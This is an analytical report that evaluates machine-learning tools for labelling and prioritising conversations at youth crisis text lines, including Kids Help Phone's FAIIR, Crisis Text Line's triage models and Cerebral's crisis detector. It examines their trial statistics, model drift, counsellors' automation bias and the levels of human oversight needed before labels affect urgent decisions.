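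According to CityNews' *Kids Help Phone reports sharp increase in young people seeking help overnight* (2026), a new conversation now begins on Kids Help Phone's text service every 90 seconds on average, which works out to 960 a day, or roughly a thousand. At the 0.25 threshold, counsellors would see a suicide suggestion on about a quarter of their closing forms, and about four in ten of those suggestions would differ from what they would have recorded on their own.

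Some of the 105 unmatched suggestions may be right, for example if a counsellor discussed suicide with someone but recorded only depression. Others are probably wrong, for example where the service user was grieving for a friend who died by suicide. The trial cannot show how many belong to each group. To find out, experts could read a random sample of the 105 without knowing what FAIIR suggested. They should also read some of the 721 conversations in which neither FAIIR nor the counsellor applied the label, in case both missed conversations where it was needed.

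Because the label is broad and the conversations were complete, these numbers do not show how many people in immediate danger FAIIR would identify from an opening message.

### How text services order their queues

Crisis Text Line has used software on live conversations since its launch in 2013. At first, the software used a list of 50 words, which staff had chosen mostly by instinct, and moved anyone who used one of them in their opening messages to the top of the queue. According to *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, an early Crisis Text Line post about the list's replacement, the list raised false alarms when someone denied being suicidal or was talking about another person, and it missed people who described their danger in other words.

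The replacement learned which words and phrases mattered from the opening messages of people whom counsellors later rated as high risk. It used pointwise mutual information, which compares how common a phrase is in one group with how common it is overall:

PMI = log(share of high-risk openings with the phrase ÷ share of all openings with the phrase)

If a phrase appears in 2% of high-risk openings and 0.5% of all openings, it is four times as common in the high-risk group as overall, so its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive and it counts towards a flag. A phrase that is less common in high-risk openings than overall has a negative PMI. The software can therefore learn that some phrases containing an alarming word are not a sign of high risk.

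Crisis Text Line tested this version on more than 45,000 new conversations and reported 52% fewer false alarms, a 13% lower miss rate and an accuracy of 90.2%. It did not publish the numbers behind these percentages, so the 13% lower miss rate could mean that the share of people missed fell from 10% to 8.7% or from 40% to about 35%.

By December 2017, Crisis Text Line had switched to a group of neural networks to identify people at severe imminent risk. Its paper, *Detecting Crisis*, reports that the networks identified 86% of these people, and that the service could answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. In one conversation that month, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds and emergency services found the person within an hour.

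These early figures come from the organisation itself, without an independent audit, and are best treated as a historical record. The neural networks learned from conversations that counsellors had labelled as being about suicide, but the 86% refers to the much smaller group at imminent risk, and the post does not explain who decided which people belonged to that group. It is also unclear who counts as a high-risk texter in the 94% figure. If the term means people whom the software flagged, the figure excludes the 14% it missed, and only about 81% of people at severe imminent risk (0.86 × 0.94) would have been both flagged and answered within five minutes.

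The neural networks also used only the opening messages. Crisis Text Line expected a later version to follow the whole conversation and detect suicide risk five to ten minutes before a counsellor could, but the post includes no test of this prediction.

Kids Help Phone's priority flag comes from a Crisis Text Line algorithm, but the rules that Obadinma and colleagues describe resemble the original word list more than the neural networks. If a service user's first message contains any of 56 English or 73 French words, the software raises their priority. In an early post, Crisis Text Line defined imminent risk as requiring a plan to act within 24 hours, while Kids Help Phone's definition allows 48. A high flag at one service may therefore not mean quite the same as a high-risk rating at the other.

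The medium flag is supposed to indicate suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 87% of archived conversations had one. But in the silent trial, counsellors recorded suicide in about 17% of conversations and self-harm in about 8%, so at most a quarter had either label. Counsellors leave some labels out, but hardly often enough to explain the gap. The medium flag seems to be the default for almost everyone who does not get a high flag.

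This limits how much the flag can help prioritize the queue. Out of 1,000 people, about 130 would move ahead and the other 870 would stay in one large group. In the archived test, roughly a third of conversations with the suicide label had a high flag. If the same share applies here, about 58 of the 174 people whose conversations receive the suicide label would move ahead, and about 116 would wait among the 870. Those 116 are not a count of missed emergencies, because many may have had only passing thoughts of suicide, but a medium flag is still no reason to assume that someone is safe.

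### A crisis detector with human review

The best-documented live system is software used at a different kind of service, Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health treatment online. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. Cerebral's patients message their care team about things like appointments and medication. Fewer than one message in a hundred reveals a crisis, which the researchers defined as possible suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or thoughts of killing someone else.

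Every ten minutes, the software collects new messages and checks them against a list of 275 words and phrases. A logistic regression model then scores only the messages that match, using phrases of up to five words. If the score is above the threshold, the message appears in a workplace chat channel with a link to the patient's record. A crisis specialist reads it, decides what to do and marks whether the flag was appropriate.

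Staff also kept reporting any crisis they found in messages the software had not flagged. The model could bring a message to a specialist sooner, but it could not close a case or contact a patient.

The researchers chose the threshold more openly than most. They asked a group of six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and the group settled on 20. If the model's scores had been exact probabilities, that ratio would have implied a threshold of 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048. They were not, and the researchers used 0.01.

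In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, according to most of the paper, though one caption and part of the methods give 120,471. The software flagged about 780 of them, or 25 a day. Precision was 0.66, so specialists read around nine false alarms a day, which seems like little extra work to find about 17 real crises a day.

The reported recall of 97.5% is probably a little too high for the whole system. It matches the recall of the second stage alone, in which the model flagged about 516 of the 529 crises that had passed the word list. The word list had also filtered out some crises, four according to the paper's error analysis but 28 according to a table. Including these would lower recall to 97% with four or 93% with 28.

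The software may have missed other crises that nobody discovered. The researchers assumed a message was not a crisis if the software did not flag it and no member of staff reported it. This assumption is reasonable because Cerebral's policy required staff to pass every crisis to the specialists, but it relies on the same busy people the software was meant to help. The specialists also knew that the software had flagged the messages they were judging, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

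#### Why the live results looked better

The model did much better in live use than in the archived test, which is the reverse of what one would usually expect:

| Measure | Archived test | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that were crises | 33% | about 0.5% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Non-crisis messages correctly left unflagged | 12% | 97% |

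The archived test was unusually hard. Real crises are so rare that the researchers looked for them in messages patients sent in the week before a recorded crisis. Many of the non-crisis messages therefore came from people already struggling, and their wording was hard to tell apart from that of crisis messages. In October, most messages were routine. The researchers had also retrained the model on all 1,202 labelled messages before using it, so the two columns do not show results for exactly the same model.

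Swaminathan and colleagues' further check is less convincing. They removed non-crisis messages from the October data until crises were as common as in the archived test, and AUC fell to 0.82. But removing such messages at random should leave AUC almost unchanged, because AUC does not depend on how common crises are. The paper describes the removed messages as "true negatives". If these were only messages that the model had classified correctly, removing them would have lowered AUC however good the model was. Their other evidence is better. Non-crisis messages in October were shorter and had much lower scores, which suggests that they really were easier to recognise.

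A model's live performance depends heavily on who writes in. Cerebral's software mostly had to distinguish crisis messages from routine administrative ones. Almost everyone who writes to Kids Help Phone does so because something is wrong, so the same method would probably raise far more false alarms there.

### What faster responses prove

With Cerebral's software, the daily median time between a patient sending a message and a specialist assessing it reportedly ranged from 8 to 13 minutes in October 2022. Before the software, response times averaged over nine hours, according to an internal analysis.

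This comparison mixes two kinds of average. The older figure appears to be a mean, which a few long waits can pull up. Suppose staff answer eight messages within 10 minutes but leave two for 45 hours over a weekend. The mean wait is about nine hours, but the median is 10 minutes. Cerebral's median wait was probably much longer than 10 minutes before it began using the software, but the published numbers are not enough to work out how much longer.

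The older figure also seems to cover chat messages in general, while the newer one covers only messages that the software flagged. The newer figure therefore leaves out crises that the software missed, and those patients may have waited longest. The measured wait ended when a specialist marked the flag as appropriate or inappropriate, which may have been before anyone contacted the patient.

Even so, the software very likely helped. Specialists assessed flagged messages within about a minute of seeing them, which would be hard if they had to search through more than 3,000 patient messages a day. Most of the delay came before a specialist saw the message. The software ran every ten minutes, so a message waited five minutes on average, and other steps added a few more. Running the software every minute would probably save more time than improving the model.

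Swaminathan and colleagues also cite Crisis Text Line, where the median wait for high-risk texters fell from 8 minutes to 3 after it introduced machine learning. A quarter of these texters waited over 35 minutes before the change and over 11 minutes after it. Crisis Text Line's earlier waits are a more relevant baseline for other crisis lines than Cerebral's nine hours, because service users at both Crisis Text Line and Kids Help Phone wait in a live queue.

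A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes. The service may have recruited more counsellors at the same time, or moved some to the night shift. Services also tend to introduce new tools after a bad period, when waits might have improved anyway. If the software changes which people count as high risk, the before and after figures describe different groups.

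Moving a flagged person from tenth place in the queue to first makes nine others wait one turn longer, because the number of counsellors stays the same. This is the right choice if the flag is correct, but if it is wrong, one of the nine may be in greater danger. A service that reports shorter waits for flagged people should therefore also report the waits of everyone else, especially unflagged people who turned out to be at high risk.

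A silent trial can provide a better baseline. For several weeks, the software would record when it would have flagged each message, while staff worked without it. The service would then switch it on and compare waits for the same kind of message before and after. A change in staffing or demand could still explain a difference, and ruling that out takes a randomised trial. A shorter wait also would not prove that people were safer. Swaminathan and colleagues leave the effect on hospital admissions and emergency visits to future research.

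### Whether FAIIR is in live use

Kids Help Phone does not appear to have made FAIIR part of routine work by May 2026, but its published statements are not conclusive. In the February 2025 preprint, Obadinma and colleagues described real-time use as their immediate next step. In May 2026, Badawi and colleagues still described volunteers choosing issue labels themselves at the end of each conversation, and called the task time-consuming and challenging. They listed on-screen tools for counsellors as future work.

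Kids Help Phone's recent announcements concern other uses of AI. In October 2025, it announced that it was prototyping a generative AI tool for young people (Kids Help Phone, 2025). The tool is meant to assess their level of risk and start the appropriate safety steps, with a clinical professional always available. Kids Help Phone's *$3.2M Funding Secures AI-Powered Future for Youth Mental Health* (2026) describes a simulator in which trainee volunteers will practise with invented service users and receive feedback. The simulator will draw on more than 750,000 past conversations. Training is a sensible place to start because a bad suggestion there is much easier to correct than one during a real emergency.

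If Kids Help Phone introduces FAIIR, the 2023 trial will be old evidence of how well it performs. The charity's text service has grown considerably since then. Kids Help Phone (2026) counted more than 273,000 text conversations in 2025, 30% more than the year before. A new silent trial would be worth the effort, because an outdated model could do harm and counsellors already produce the labels the trial needs.

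### How a model goes out of date

A model can lose accuracy without any change to its software, because the conversations change. Researchers call this drift. The most obvious cause is changing language, especially young people's slang. Word lists are particularly vulnerable. In Cerebral's error analysis, the four crises that never reached the model were described in phrases missing from its word list. The researchers reviewed these misses so they could add new phrases. Without such reviews, a list can fail for months without anyone noticing, because a message that matches nothing triggers no alert.

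Language models handle new wording better because they use the surrounding text, but they have limits too. FAIIR's training data ended in February 2023. Badawi and colleagues say future work should test whether their own method remains stable as young people's language changes.

The people who contact a service can change as well. Kids Help Phone is adding a messaging button to the websites of youth organisations, with 75 new partnerships planned over four years, many of them in Black, Indigenous and newcomer communities. People who arrive this way may open a conversation differently from those who text the service directly, and may have different problems. In AM800 CKLW's *‘Something is going on with young people today’* (2026), a Kids Help Phone volunteer says that many of her conversations are with adults. This is one person's experience, but a service could easily check it against its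 own surveys.

More recently, the Irish messaging service spunout has reported that more young people are contacting it because an AI chatbot referred them, and that they arrive in greater distress (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). A model trained before such referrals became common would have few examples of these conversations in its training data. These conversations might also begin in an unfamiliar way, perhaps with a summary of what the person had already told the chatbot.

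A change in the mix of people can alter a model's precision even if the model recognises each kind of conversation as well as before. In the silent trial, FAIIR suggested the suicide label in about 12.7% of the conversations where the counsellor had not recorded it (105 out of 826). The table below keeps that rate and the recall of 0.87 fixed, and changes only how many conversations in 1,000 have the label:

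| Conversations with the label | Found | Missed | Not matching | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 76 | 11 | 116 | 0.39 |
| 174 | 151 | 23 | 105 | 0.59 |
| 261 | 227 | 34 | 94 | 0.71 |

If the new messaging buttons brought in many people with everyday worries, precision could fall towards the figure in the first row, and counsellors might start to ignore the suggestions. Growth at night could have the opposite effect. Kids Help Phone's overnight texts rose by 24% in the first half of 2026, and Crisis Text Line reported in an early post that the largest influx of people at imminent risk came between midnight and 4am. If Kids Help Phone has a similar pattern, precision and the number of missed conversations could both rise, and a manager who followed only precision would think the model was improving.

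Changes inside the service can cause drift too. If counsellors were trained to record isolation more often, FAIIR's recall for that label would fall even if conversations stayed the same. FAIIR would also be out of date if Kids Help Phone adopted the list of 39 labels or Crisis Text Line changed the algorithm behind the priority flag.

Drift becomes harder to detect after a model goes live. Counsellors who see a suggestion may accept it without much thought, which would move their labels closer to the model's. Measured agreement could then rise even as the model became worse at recognising new problems. To check for drift, the service can regularly hide the suggestions for a random sample of conversations and compare the model's labels with those that counsellors choose unaided.

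The sample of conversations with hidden suggestions has to be fairly large. At Cerebral, daily recall ranged from 89% to 100%, but there were only about 18 crises a day, so two misses were enough to produce the lowest figure, and one day's low recall is not evidence of drift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in FAIIR's recall for suicide from 0.87 to 0.80, Kids Help Phone would need about 200 conversations with that label. At the rate in the silent trial, it would have to hide the suggestions in roughly 1,150 randomly chosen conversations, or a little more than a day's texts. Counsellors record physical abuse in fewer than 1% of conversations, so finding 200 examples would take more than 21,000 conversations, or about three weeks of texts with every suggestion hidden.

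## What counsellors do with a suggestion

A suggested label affects the record only through what the counsellor does with it. Counsellors may accept a wrong label, reject a right one, or stop looking for issues the model left out. A silent trial cannot measure any of this. The closest trial at a crisis service tested suggested replies rather than labels. Experiments with labels have mostly used paid online workers. Some of the best evidence on urgent decisions comes from a child-abuse hotline and an ambulance service.

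### The Dutch helpline trial

*Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at 113 Suicide Prevention, the national Dutch helpline. Some counsellors could use a new tool during their chats, and the others worked as usual.

When a counsellor clicked a button, the software converted the recent messages into a list of numbers representing their meaning. It compared this list with 91,252 others from past chats and displayed the five closest matches. Each match included the earlier counsellor's reply and the three messages before it. All the replies came from 3,816 chats that service users had rated positively. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so counsellors would put suggestions into their own words.

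The tool suggested similar situations and replies, so the trial did not directly test suggested labels. The tool also worked only on request, whereas a closing form could show suggested labels to every counsellor after every conversation.

The researchers planned for 74 counsellors, each rating up to ten shifts. Forty signed up, but only 15 completed a questionnaire, and a second round of recruitment added 33 more. The final groups were 27 counsellors with the tool and 21 without it, who rated 167 shifts in total. The abstract gives 188 shifts, but according to the results section, 188 is the number of times counsellors used the tool.

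After each shift, counsellors rated from 1 to 10 how well they had been able to handle difficult situations. The average was 7.54 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The trial was too small to show that the tool has no effect. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a plausible range for the effect from 1 point worse to 0.3 points better, and the real range is probably wider because many counsellors rated several shifts. The ratings also measure counsellors' confidence, which may be only weakly related to how much they helped people.

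Counsellors took an average of 43.8 seconds to reply in chats where they used the tool and 47.3 seconds in other chats, a difference that could again be due to chance. Chats with the tool lasted longer, at 66 minutes compared with 52. Salmi and colleagues think counsellors may have turned to the tool in difficult conversations, which is plausible, but a longer chat also gives a counsellor more opportunities to use it.

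Counsellors did not use the tool much, at most two or three times a shift on average. The researchers could analyse 180 of the 188 uses:

| Uses counted | Number | With a usable suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 113 (63%) |
| Without those at the very start or end of a chat | 152 | 103 (68%) |
| Also without badly timed ones | 64 | 53 (83%) |

The 83% in the paper's abstract therefore applies to only about a third of the uses. In many of the others, the counsellor had already replied or the service user was still writing. Salmi and colleagues attribute this to inexperience with the tool or a lack of trust in it. Some counsellors may have wanted to compare their own reply with earlier ones. For a label, this order would be safer, because the counsellor would decide before seeing the suggestion.

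In the 64 well-timed uses, counsellors adopted a suggestion 15 times, used parts of one 21 times and wrote something different 28 times. They used nothing from the 11 sets of suggestions that the researchers judged unusable. However, the trial provides little evidence of whether counsellors can recognise a bad suggestion, because the same two researchers decided whether a suggestion was usable and whether the counsellor had used it. They were unlikely to call a suggestion unusable after seeing it in the counsellor's reply.

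### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or its lack of output, despite other evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, a counsellor might accept "bullying" for a conversation about an ordinary argument between friends. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a counsellor might leave out "suicide" because it was not suggested, even though the service user had mentioned it.

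A missing label is harder to notice than a wrong one because the screen shows nothing to disagree with. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating AI in clinical decisions, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating a missing alert or a low risk score as reassurance. At a crisis service, the danger would be greatest if counsellors came to rely on the model's suggestions to decide when to ask about suicide.

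Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first answer people see pulls their own answer towards it. It does not require trust in machines, since a colleague's label could have the same effect. It is strongest where several answers are plausible, as is often the case with overlapping labels such as "isolation" and "depression". A counsellor may think carefully about the suggested label and still judge it more favourably than if they had started with an empty form.

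Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the experiment was designed to build trust and then included many wrong suggestions, these results do not predict the error rate in a working hospital, let alone at a crisis line. They do give reason to doubt that training would fully protect counsellors from the same effect.

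### How far suggestions change people's labels

Crisis counsellors choose from a long list of overlapping labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied a similar task. They asked 410 online workers to label quotes from community discussions, mostly about health and vaccination in New York. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which appeared as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

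When workers did not see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels it had proposed. When they did see them, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. Marking the suggestions as coming from AI did not noticeably change how helpful people found them. Highlighting them in advance had the largest effect on unanimous decisions. All five workers chose a suggested label 38% of the time when it was already highlighted, compared with 8% when they had not seen the suggestion.

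Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggested labels, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, although some of the increase probably came from an extra question about how good the suggestions were. In the New York discussions, people who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that checked basic understanding. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that their labels had improved.

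Suggested labels could distort a service's reports. Workers applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 New York quotes without suggestions, and to 19 with GPT-4's suggestions in plain text. An analyst would have drawn different conclusions about why people got vaccinated, even though the quotes were the same.

The effort of correcting a suggestion also affects whether people accept it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Each value was either right or wrong, unlike a disputed issue label. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

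So if a counsellor can accept a label on a closing form with one click but has to search a long list to replace it, more wrong labels will probably stay in the record. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitudes mattered more than demographic characteristics, and people who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it. A service that tested suggestions only with enthusiastic volunteers might therefore catch unusually few of the model's mistakes.

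Neither experiment involved crisis counsellors. A counsellor who has just spent an hour talking to someone knows the conversation far better than an online worker knows a short quote, and may be harder to influence. But the counsellor may also be exhausted and have another person waiting, which could make them easier to influence. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-abuse hotline

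De-Arteaga and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in real decisions at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that used public records about the family to give a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be taken into care, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

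A technical fault made some scores wrong, though most were correct or close. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers paid attention to the scores. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports, compared with 58% of similar reports before, while the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they evidently also acted on reasons for concern that the displayed scores did not reflect. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports for which it was too low, compared with around 30% of the others.

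The evidence on scores that were too high is less reassuring. Workers investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked for near-automatic investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. What callers said may have justified some of the latter investigations. Below the highest scores, workers responded less clearly to overestimates than to underestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the caller's account and check the original records. Most importantly for crisis services, the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New volunteers who had always seen suggested labels would have less practice at judging a conversation without them. The study used records of past decisions, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. Workers may have given more weight to other information without ever noticing that a score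 was wrong.

### Alerts that dispatchers did not act on

People can also rely too little on a model. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen. Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers, most of whom were nurses, detected 77.5%. When the model identified a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

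The alerts made little measurable difference. Among 654 confirmed cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with an alert and 90.5% without one, and took about 1.7 minutes to do so in both groups. By a rough calculation, the effect of alerts on recognition could plausibly range from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. However, the high recognition rate without alerts left little room for improvement.

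Still, in 22 cases the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though the alert was on the screen. The dispatchers' caution is understandable, since about four in five alerts were false. Crisis counsellors could likewise learn to dismiss rare labels. In FAIIR's silent trial, seven in ten suggestions for physical abuse did not match the counsellor's label, and a counsellor who has rejected several may reject the next without much thought.

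The Danish trial only included calls that the model had flagged as suspected cardiac arrests, so it cannot show how dispatchers reacted when the model missed one. A service that wanted to know whether the lack of a suggestion reassures its counsellors would also need to study conversations in which the model made no suggestion.

### From a label to an instruction

The wording of a suggestion can affect how closely people follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to choose the police only if the man might become violent.

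The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. Without AI advice, participants showed no clear bias. Other participants received advice from a model trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the model recommended an action, clinicians' odds of choosing the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. For non-experts, the odds were 1.55 and 1.72 times as high.

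When the same biased model only flagged a risk of violence, neither group's decisions showed clear signs of bias. The flags influenced decisions much less, which limits both the harm from a bad model and the benefit from a good one. Clinicians still followed an unbiased model's flags to some extent.

The experiment used short written cases with no real person in danger, and the summaries stated race and religion so openly that participants may have been on their guard. It also does not rule out a modest effect of biased flags. But it is the closest evidence on emergency intervention, and it suggests that services should consider what a label leads to as well as how it is worded. For example, if a service's rules require a call to the police whenever "imminent risk" appears, staff may treat the label as an instruction even though it is worded as a description.

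### How accepted suggestions raise a model's score

Schroeder and colleagues also measured how much a model's score can rise when labellers have seen its suggestions. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against the labels of people who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of people who had, although its suggestions were identical in both comparisons. The F1 of Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. An open review of FAIIR's labels could also inflate its score, because the reviewers see the labels before judging them.

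A calculation based on FAIIR's silent trial shows how this could happen at a crisis service. It starts from the trial's figures for the suicide label at a threshold of 0.25, and assumes that counsellors who see the suggestions follow FAIIR in about half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it:

| In 1,000 conversations | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
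| Suicide labels that counsellors record | 174 | 215 |
| Suggestions that match | 151 | 203 |
| Suggestions that do not match | 105 | 53 |
| Recorded labels that FAIIR did not suggest | 23 | 12 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

FAIIR looks much better in the last column, although it has not changed. Kids Help Phone's reports would also show 24% more conversations about suicide, even if young people were contacting the service about the same problems as before.

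The 52 extra matches would raise F1 by the same amount whether they were right or wrong, so F1 cannot be used to tell better labelling from compliance. The records may have improved, since some of the matches could be conversations in which a busy counsellor would have forgotten the label. Agreement between counsellors has the same weakness, because two people who see the same suggestion are more likely to choose the same label, which raises their kappa whether or not the label is right. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's errors were more systematic when they started from suggested labels. Such errors are less likely to cancel out when a service adds up its records.

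The effect can grow when the service trains a new model on these records. Let r be the share of similar conversations in which counsellors would record a label on their own. When the model suggests the label, a share a of the counsellors who would have left it out now accept it. When the model does not suggest it, a share b of those who would have recorded it now leave it out. The new shares are:

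with a suggestion: r + a × (1 − r)

without a suggestion: r × (1 − b)

Suppose counsellors record isolation in 30% of one kind of conversation and 20% of another. A model trained on their labels would give scores of around 0.30 and 0.20, so with a threshold of 0.25 it would suggest isolation only for the first kind. If a and b are both 0.5, counsellors will now record isolation in 65% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and the next model will learn scores close to these new shares. The difference between the two kinds in the archive has grown from 10 to 55 percentage points only because the threshold fell between the two scores.

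Hiding the suggestions for some conversations gives a fairer comparison, but may not completely restore counsellors' independence. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) describes experiments in which people classified tissue samples, first with an AI's recommendations and then without them. The experiments built on work by Vicente and Matute, whose participants kept making a biased AI's mistakes after its recommendations stopped. If counsellors do the same, even labels they choose unaided will gradually become more like the model's. Labels collected before the model goes live are therefore especially valuable, because nobody can collect them later.

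### What helpline staff want help with

One helpline had 163 issue categories, of which counsellors could choose up to three per conversation. Counsellors said the long list did not overwhelm them, because they mostly used a few familiar categories. When Tech Matters began working with helplines on its Aselo platform, it had assumed that choosing categories was one of the hardest parts of the paperwork. Across the helplines, about two-thirds of labels came from the ten most common categories. Counsellors had more trouble remembering how similar categories differed and finding the ones that reports required.

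Tech Matters tested GPT-4o mini against a simple rule that always chose the three most common labels. The model did better at two of the three helplines. Tech Matters then paused its work on suggested categories to examine with helplines how they choose and change their categories. This was sensible, because clearer definitions would help counsellors with or without AI. If two categories have confusing definitions, a model will have trouble telling them apart too, and its suggestion may only hide the confusion.

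Counsellors were more positive about draft summaries. In a trial, they rated about 60% of the drafts and described 81% of those as very accurate. They edited some drafts but often kept them largely unchanged. They also finished the paperwork in under 30 seconds in a slightly higher proportion of chats. Tech Matters regards the edits as a sign of active engagement. But 30 seconds is not long to check three paragraphs against a difficult conversation, so counsellors may have left a summary unchanged because it was accurate or because they hadn't read it. To find out, someone would need to compare a sample of accepted summaries with the transcripts.

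*Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* (Greaves and Colucci, 2025) reports interviews with 13 volunteers and staff at Shout about AI that would talk to service users itself. Their answers don't show how they would react to suggested labels, but some of their concerns apply to labels too. One volunteer wondered how AI would cope with people who struggle to spell or to find words for their feelings. A labelling model could also be less accurate for these people, particularly if it was trained mostly on more fluent messages. Another volunteer said that some service users are afraid the service will call the police, an ambulance or their school. If these users learned that software was assessing their risk, they might withhold the information a counsellor most needs.

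### When service users suspect a machine

Some service users already doubt that they are talking to a person. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with the Vandrevala Foundation's crisis helpline in India. Trained counsellors handled all of the conversations, without AI assistance from the helpline. A language model search of the transcripts found 1,157 conversations in which the service user suspected AI. The share of such conversations rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

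In about a fifth of the 1,157 conversations, service users said explicitly that they wanted a human, while only two preferred AI. Suspicion often followed unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies, or long delays. Some people may also have been reacting to the automated messages at the start of many chats.

Service users would not normally see a suggested issue label, so the label itself is unlikely to make them suspicious. But a counsellor who stops to review suggestions during a conversation may reply more slowly, and one who follows them too closely may sound less personal. Showing suggestions only after the conversation avoids both problems.

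Counsellors usually responded to the suspicion with reassurance. In 82% of these cases, the service user became less suspicious or moved on. When counsellors steered the conversation back to the person's problem without answering, 48% moved on, and the rest kept asking, became frustrated or left. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a direct answer seems the better choice. Counsellors at a service that uses suggested labels can truthfully say that they are human, but they can't promise that no AI is involved. They will need an honest answer if someone asks whether software is reading their messages.

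## The human oversight needed before a label affects an urgent decision

A wrong label does far more harm in an emergency than in an annual report, so labels used in emergencies need much more checking. The scale below grades uses of a label by what could happen to someone if the label were wrong. Its time limits are only a starting point.

| What the label affects | Evidence needed first | Who decides | How fast | If the model fails |
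|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and reports | A silent trial and a blind review of each label | The counsellor accepts or rejects the label, and an analyst checks the totals | Days or weeks | Counsellors label conversations unaided |
| Supervision and audit | The same, plus an estimate of how many serious cases the model misses | A supervisor who has read the transcript | Within a day, or within an hour for possible abuse or danger | Supervisors choose conversations at random and from counsellors' referrals |
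| Queue order | A silent trial on opening messages alone, and waiting times for everyone | Clinical managers set the rule, and the counsellor's assessment then replaces the flag | Seconds for the flag, minutes for a human reply | The queue runs in order of arrival, with a maximum wait |
| Emergency intervention or mandatory report | A trial of the whole procedure that counts both missed people and unwanted interventions | The counsellor and a supervisor, based on the conversation itself | Minutes | The procedure continues without the model |

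Human oversight is difficult in the queue because the software has to sort people before anyone has read their messages. Oversight therefore depends mostly on the rule that managers set in advance. A flag can reasonably move someone forward, but it should never leave anyone else waiting beyond a fixed limit.

In an emergency, a label can prompt the counsellor to ask a direct question or bring in a supervisor sooner. The counsellor should not call the police because of a label, or decide against calling them because there is none. No published model performs nearly well enough to justify a larger role. The Sahar model for imminent risk detected only about half of the chats it was built to detect.

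Software can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) tested language models on transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. They counted any model answer that their software could not interpret as "no". This is harmless in a test, but in a live queue it would make a software fault look like low risk. A counsellor's screen should show "not assessed" instead.

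### Where FAIIR belongs on the scale

Obadinma and colleagues claim that FAIIR helps emergency interventions and mandatory reports take place, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. FAIIR has had a silent trial and a small expert review, and it could reasonably help with statistics after a newer trial and a larger review. They have not tested it on opening messages, so it can't yet be used to order a queue, and its suicide label is too broad for a supervisor to identify who needs an ambulance.

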